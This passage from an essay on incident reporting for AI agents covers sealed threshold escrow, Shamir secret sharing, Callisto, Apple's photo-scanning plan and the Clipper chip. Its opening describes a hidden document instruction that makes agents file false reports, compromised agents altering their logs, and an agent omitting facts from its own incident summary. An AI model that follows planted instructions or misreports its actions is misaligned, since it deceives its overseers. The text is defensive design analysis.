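Reporting channels for models inside a developer's own offices raise few of the difficulties that a channel from the hospital would. A full report on the clerk's deletion, with everything on the investigators' list, would contain the patients' scans, the clerk's instructions and perhaps the access tokens that let the agent log in on her behalf. Sending it would also break the promise of zero data retention, unless the hospital had agreed to the report. A short code for the agent's version, the type of command, the number of files and the likely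 cause would reveal much less. But the developer would still learn that this account had an incident, and if the hospital received a copy, it could work out that the clerk had given the agent access to the folder.

Attackers could exploit the channel by hiding an instruction in a document that makes agents report a deletion that never happened. If 5,000 agents read that document, the developer could receive 5,000 false reports, and checking the sender would not help because every report would come from a real customer's agent. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which someone attacks an organisation to force it to file a report, hoping that the report will disclose its secrets. They also warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs, and that an attacker who knows what triggers a report can avoid triggering one.

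Ordinary software outside the model should therefore trigger routine reports and fill them in from its own log of commands. A hidden instruction could still make the agent delete real files, but it could not add a false deletion to the report or put a patient's name in a form that has no field for one. The log would also record what an agent omits from its own account, as happened with the incident summary in the experiment with the planted secret.

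Who should receive the report depends on what happened. After an accidental deletion, the clerk should hear about it first, because she may be able to restore the files from a backup. The developer needs only the code. The hospital's technical staff need to know that files are missing, but not necessarily whose session deleted them. An intermediary could collect the clerk's account if she chose to give one.

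If the agent's software suspects a serious crime, telling the user or the hospital might warn the culprit. Automated safety alerts that go only to the customer carry the same risk. The developer is then the obvious recipient, but it should not pass the suspicion straight to the police, because false alarms would probably outnumber real cases. Someone has to read the conversation first, but with zero data retention the suspect may hold the only copy.

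## Sealed reports that open only on a condition

Escrow means leaving a sealed copy of something with a third party, who may open it only on a stated condition. A front organisation could not destroy the evidence by deleting its conversations if a third party held a sealed copy. A clerk could also write down what happened today and stay hidden until others report the same fault.

"Escrow" covers two arrangements with very different risks. In report escrow, an author seals an account of one event. In key escrow, a third party holds a spare key that opens everything encrypted under it. Suppose each of the hospital's 2,000 staff has one conversation a week, and the hospital stores 30 days of conversations under its master key. Somebody who misuses a spare copy of that key can read about 8,600 conversations, whereas misuse of the clerk's sealed report reveals one deletion.

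### Splitting a secret with a straight line

Either arrangement is safer if no one can unseal a report alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. Padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's threshold scheme gives each person a single number.

Take the secret 5 and work modulo 11. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

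f(x) = 5 + 3x

The secret is 5, the height of the line y = 5 + 3x at x = 0, with all arithmetic modulo 11. The dealer gives the three holders the points (1, 8), (2, 0) and (3, 3). The second point has height 0 because 5 + 6 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. The first two holders can combine their points to recover the secret. From x = 1 to x = 2, the line's height changes by 0 − 8 = −8, or 3 modulo 11, so its height at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. Any other two of the three points give the same answer.

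A single point reveals nothing about the secret. The point (1, 8) fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 8, a secret of 7 with a slope of 1, and every other secret with exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has. To require k holders, the dealer uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients, which for three holders is a parabola.

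Shamir points out that a scheme in which any three of five shares reveal the secret survives the loss of two shares and the theft of two others. The dealer can also periodically issue new shares of the same secret, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen this year with one stolen next year.

### Why nobody wants to report first

The idea of sealing reports until others arrive comes from work on sexual harassment. A lone accuser risks disbelief and retaliation, so victims who would support an accusation may all wait for someone else to accuse first. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed an agent who holds each complaint and forwards it only when another person has complained about the same individual. The complaints also carry more weight, because no one could have copied a complaint that was still sealed.

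Escrow can backfire, as Ayres and Unkovic showed in a simulation. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly if there were no escrow. With escrow, 5% of those victims would use it instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise stay silent. The chance that a harasser faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, but 74% of the sealed complaints never found a match, and harassers with only one victim became slightly safer. When the assumed share of open complaints was raised to 70%, escrow reduced the number of investigations. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. Escrow helps when most victims are silent and each culprit has many victims. A faulty agent that deletes 300 people's files a week fits those conditions fairly well.

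Raising the trigger from two complaints to three left 97% of complaints unmatched. Ayres and Unkovic therefore prefer a trigger of two. They would let a complainant go ahead alone at any time, but not withdraw a complaint for a year or two, because otherwise somebody could deposit a false one, see whether it matched, and take it back.

### Two reports that unlock each other

An ordinary escrow agent can read every complaint it holds, and so can anybody who bribes, hacks or subpoenas the agent. The US non-profit Callisto ran an escrow of this kind at 13 universities. Arun, Kate and colleagues report in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) that survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't. Part of that difference may be because more determined survivors were more likely to visit the site.

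Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe a later version in which the organisation's own staff can never read a report:

1. The user's browser exchanges an identifier of the accused, such as a phone number, for a random-looking value that is the same for everybody who names that person. Callisto's key server uses a secret key to supply the value without seeing the identifier, like the randomness server in STAR.
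2. From this value the browser derives a label, a slope a and a secret k, and so obtains the line y = ax + k.
3. It uses a hash of the user's account ID as x and calculates her point on the line.
4. It encrypts her account of the event with a fresh key and locks that key with k. It then encrypts the point and the locked key for a lawyer outside Callisto, and sends everything to a database with the label.
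5. When two labels in the database agree, the lawyers combine the two points, recover k and open both accounts.

Two strangers who report the same person hold two points on the same line, without a dealer distributing them. A user who reports the same person twice from one account produces the same point both times, so she can't trigger a match by herself.

Callisto has lawyers decrypt matched reports because attorney-client privilege protects what they read. Its employees have no keys, since a court could order them to use any they had. A match doesn't make the reports public, and each user decides what to do after talking to her own lawyer.

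### Three hospitals with one fault

Suppose the agent's clean-up followed Windows junctions and deleted files at three hospitals. No hospital wants to be the first to tell a regulator, an insurer and its patients that it lost records. Each files a sealed report that opens only when three reports describe the same fault, much as sealed accusations can be set to open when enough of them name the same person.

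The hospitals need a definition of "the same incident" because they had three separate events with the same cause. A workable rule is that two reports match if they list the same agent version, type of operation and cause, fall in the same quarter, and come from different hospitals.

As in STAR, only identical entries match, so hospitals have to choose the cause from a fixed list, and some may choose the wrong one. Callisto accepts a match on any one of several identifiers. If the hospitals did that, a match on the version alone could join all 300 deletions and open reports that have nothing else in common. A better compromise is to give each report two labels, one with the version and one without it, so that reports of the same fault still match after an update. Overlapping periods would likewise allow deletions on 30 June and 1 July to match.

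The x value has to come from the hospital, not the clerk. Otherwise, three clerks at one hospital who lost files from the same shared folder would open their own hospital's report.

Ayres and Unkovic point out that matched reports can differ in severity. If one person reports inappropriate jokes and another reports threats, a match leaves the second person nearly as exposed as if she had complained alone. A hospital that lost cancer scans would be in the same position if its report opened alongside two about lost staff rotas. Adding severity to the label would prevent this, but fewer reports would match.

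If the fault hit 14 hospitals a week and one in ten deposited a report, the third report would arrive after about two weeks on average. If it hit one hospital a month, the wait would be two and a half years, and a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have them. Each hospital should therefore seal the transcript with its report, along with any evidence that the transcript is genuine.

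### Several holders and a threshold for each reporter

Arun and colleagues spread the escrow over several independent organisations, each holding only a share of every report. Any group of fewer than half of them can learn neither a report's content nor its author. Each author also chooses her own threshold. If the three hospitals choose 2, 3 and 5, nothing opens, even though the hospital that chose 2 has two matches. If a fourth hospital then deposits a matching report with a threshold of 3, all the reports open except the one with a threshold of 5.

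The design addresses two weaknesses in Callisto. Callisto's key server identifies each user who logs in, so a manager with access to it could see the clerk log in two days after a deletion and guess why. Also, anyone who can query the key server for a name and read the database can count the reports about that name. Arun and colleagues have users register long before they need the system and receive one-use credentials, which only a majority of the holders can trace. The holders also file decoy reports at random times to hide the real ones.

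Rajan and colleagues object that people find it harder to trust a group than a single accountable organisation, that whoever registers the users learns who may be reporting, and that it is unreasonable to ask a distressed person to choose a threshold. These objections are weaker for hospitals. A legal department can choose a threshold, and if every hospital registers, the register does not show which ones may be reporting.

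### Apple's threshold of 30

In August 2021 Apple announced a threshold escrow system that would run on people's phones and check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage, for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone itself would generate the sealed reports about its owner.

Each phone would carry an encrypted list of fingerprints of known images. It would compare every uploaded photo with the list without learning the result, and attach a "safety voucher" to the photo. Pinkas explains in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that the voucher has two layers of encryption. The inner layer protects a small copy of the photo with a key chosen by the phone. Apple's server can remove the outer layer only if the photo is on the list, which reveals one share of that key. The server needs 30 shares to rebuild the key, and can then view the small copies of the matching photos but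 no others.

According to Apple (2021), tests on 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches. The company assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and set the threshold at 30 matches so that fewer than one account in a trillion would be flagged by mistake. At that assumed rate, an account with a million photos would average one false match and practically never reach 30.

That calculation assumes that false matches happen by chance, but an attacker could send someone 30 pictures made to match. Educated Guesswork, a security blog, noted that the attacker would need the fingerprinting algorithm, which anyone might extract from a phone. Researchers extracted it within two weeks and produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple's defence was to check the opened copies with a second kind of fingerprint and then have a person look at them.

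The most important objection was that the list could be expanded to cover other material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the design a back door to wider surveillance and censorship. The cryptography enforces the threshold of 30 matches, but it works equally well with a list of banned political pictures. Apple would have included only fingerprints supplied by child safety organisations in at least two countries, and it promised to refuse any request to add other material. But two governments could cooperate, and Apple could keep refusing only while the law allowed it.

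Apple postponed the plan after a month and cancelled it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) quotes Erik Neuenschwander, the company's director of user privacy and child safety, who wrote that it was "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy. Apple has since faced lawsuits over the decision. CNA's *West Virginia sues Apple, saying iCloud distributed 'child porn'* reports that the state sued in February 2026 and accused the company of putting privacy before children's safety. That case will stay in the state's courts (Douglas (2026), *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*). In July a federal judge dismissed a separate class action, ruling that a 1996 law shields Apple (Chawake (2026), *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*).

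An AI developer could build something similar by sealing every conversation that a misuse classifier flags, with one share of the account's key in each. Suppose the classifier is wrong once in 10,000 conversations, and each of a million users has 1,000 conversations a year. If one flag were enough to open the records, the developer would read conversations from about 95,000 innocent people a year. With a threshold of five flags, it would usually read none. But this calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across users, and a vaccine researcher sets off the classifier repeatedly. The developer would also lack an equivalent of Apple's list of known images, because nobody has a list of every dangerous conversation.

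### The argument over spare keys

In 1993 the US government made a controversial proposal to use key escrow for encrypted telephones, through a device called the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into two parts, one held by NIST and one by the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts. Every call began with a field that contained the call's key, encrypted under the chip's key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid.

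In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that this check was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call then had strong encryption, and the police couldn't decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up the plan.

A similar trick would threaten any AI service that asked its customers to deposit sealed copies of their conversations, because a customer could seal nonsense instead. The developer can avoid this by making the sealed copies itself, since its software reads the text anyway.

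Law enforcement officials kept arguing for access to encrypted data. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that encryption was preventing investigators from carrying out lawful court orders, and said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, pointed out in 2017 that companies already guard powerful keys, such as those that sign software updates. Attorney General William Barr added in 2019 that no product is perfectly secure, so a small extra risk should be weighed against the crimes that go unsolved.

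The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), in which Abelson, Anderson and 13 other computer scientists made three technical objections. Modern systems delete each key after use so that a theft today doesn't expose earlier messages, whereas escrow would require keeping keys. Escrow would also make systems more complex, and therefore more likely to have flaws. The stored keys would attract the most capable attackers. The group also asked which countries' police would get access. The paper has the stronger case on general escrow for phones and messages, because thousands of police forces would need the escrow key every day, while a company may use an update key a few times a month in a guarded room.

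The dispute looks different for a chatbot on the developer's own computers, because the developer's software already sees the readable text and there is no private channel between two people for escrow to break. Escrow would require storing conversations, which customers with zero data retention chose to avoid, although nobody could read the stored copies without the escrow key.

### Officers who decrypt together

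Shamir's scheme is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one computer. Threshold decryption avoids this. Each officer uses her share on the sealed report, and they combine only the results. We can reuse the secret 5 and the shares 8 and 0 from the earlier example, with the calculations now modulo 23. The public key is 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23.

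1. To seal the number 3, the clerk's app picks a random number, 4. It calculates 2⁴ = 16 and 9⁴, which is 6, and stores 16 and 3 × 6 = 18.
2. The first officer raises 16 to the power of her share, 8, and gets 12. The second raises it to the power of 0 and gets 1.
3. Anybody can now square the first result and divide by the second. That gives 144, or 6.
4. Dividing 18 by 6 gives back the 3.

The third step works because twice the first share minus the second is 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Neither officer has revealed her share, and no computer has held the 5. In practice the sealed number would be the key to one report, so the officers could open that report without opening the others. They can also create their shares jointly, so no dealer knows the secret.

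Choosing the number of officers involves a trade-off. Suppose each officer answers within an hour 80% of the time, and a bribe or threat would work on 5% of them.

| Officers needed | Enough answer within an hour | Enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.00003% |

Requiring any three of five officers to open a report is safer and quicker than relying on a single officer. This assumes that the officers fail independently, which they won't if they share an employer or if one court can give orders to all of them. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* describes a real quorum in which five of seven key-holders can restore the master key that protects the internet's domain name system.

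### How the seals break

Guessing is the simplest attack on a matching escrow. Somebody who steals Callisto's server key and database can calculate the label for every possible identifier and search the database for it. Trying all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers would take less than three hours at a million guesses a second. Fault codes are even easier to guess, as with STAR. Rajan and colleagues therefore split the key between two servers with different administrators and limit how fast anybody can send queries. They also back up the key, because without it new reports could never match old ones.

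Even without the server key, a dishonest lawyer with a user account and a copy of the database could open a lone report. She would query the key server with a name, derive k as any user would, and unlock the report with her own private key. Rajan and colleagues suggest splitting the lawyer's key too, so that she would need accomplices.

Planted reports are as much of a threat here as in STAR. With a threshold of three, two false reports open a hospital's real one. Arun and colleagues attach a verified identity to each report and reveal it when the report opens, so anyone who plants a report leaves signed evidence, though this deters only people who fear the consequences. Hospitals also have the advantage that a health authority knows which ones exist and can refuse to register an invented one.

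When any three of five officers can together open sealed reports, three corrupt officers can open copies on their own computers without any log recording it. A separate organisation should therefore store the reports and release them one at a time. If three of the five lose their key shares, nobody can ever open the reports, so the officers need to replace a lost share while three good ones remain.

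A condition that somebody widens later is harder to protect against. If opening a set of reports takes key shares from three hospitals, no new policy can open them with two, and a looser rule can apply only to future reports. When officers hold the key, the condition is only a written instruction, and a law passed in 2030 could loosen it for every report sealed since 2026. The surest protection is to use a new key each month and destroy it on a fixed date. A thief who steals enough shares of one key can then open only that month's reports.

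### The report that never finds a match

A matching escrow, which holds a report until a second one matches it, doesn't help when a catastrophic risk appears in only one conversation, because no second report will come. Differential privacy also hides a single event, by limiting how much it can change the results. If a nurse has seen a colleague ask the agent about a biological weapon, the form should let her send her report at once, as Ayres and Unkovic would allow. More probably, no person has seen the conversation and only the misuse classifier has detected it.

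An emergency exception would let a quorum of officers open a flagged conversation without a match. If the classifier raises 100 false alarms a week, as in the estimate for the misuse scans, the officers would have to read them all to find the real case. At 20 minutes each, that is a full-time job for one reader, or for three if the whole quorum reads everything. They would also be reading the conversations of innocent users who had relied on a promise that nobody would.

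The exception still seems worth having for threats to many lives, provided it stays narrow. The software should make sealed emergency copies only of conversations flagged for that danger, and some of the officers should work for neither the developer nor the customer. The officers should tell innocent people afterwards that somebody read their conversation, and publish how many copies they opened. Deletion reports should have no emergency key, or the hospitals would have good reason not to deposit them.

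If the developer destroyed the emergency copies after 30 days, it would hold about 430 at any time, compared with 4.3 million conversations under an ordinary 30-day retention rule. But it would have no copy of a conversation the classifier missed, so an investigator would depend on the customer's own records or on somebody willing to report alone.
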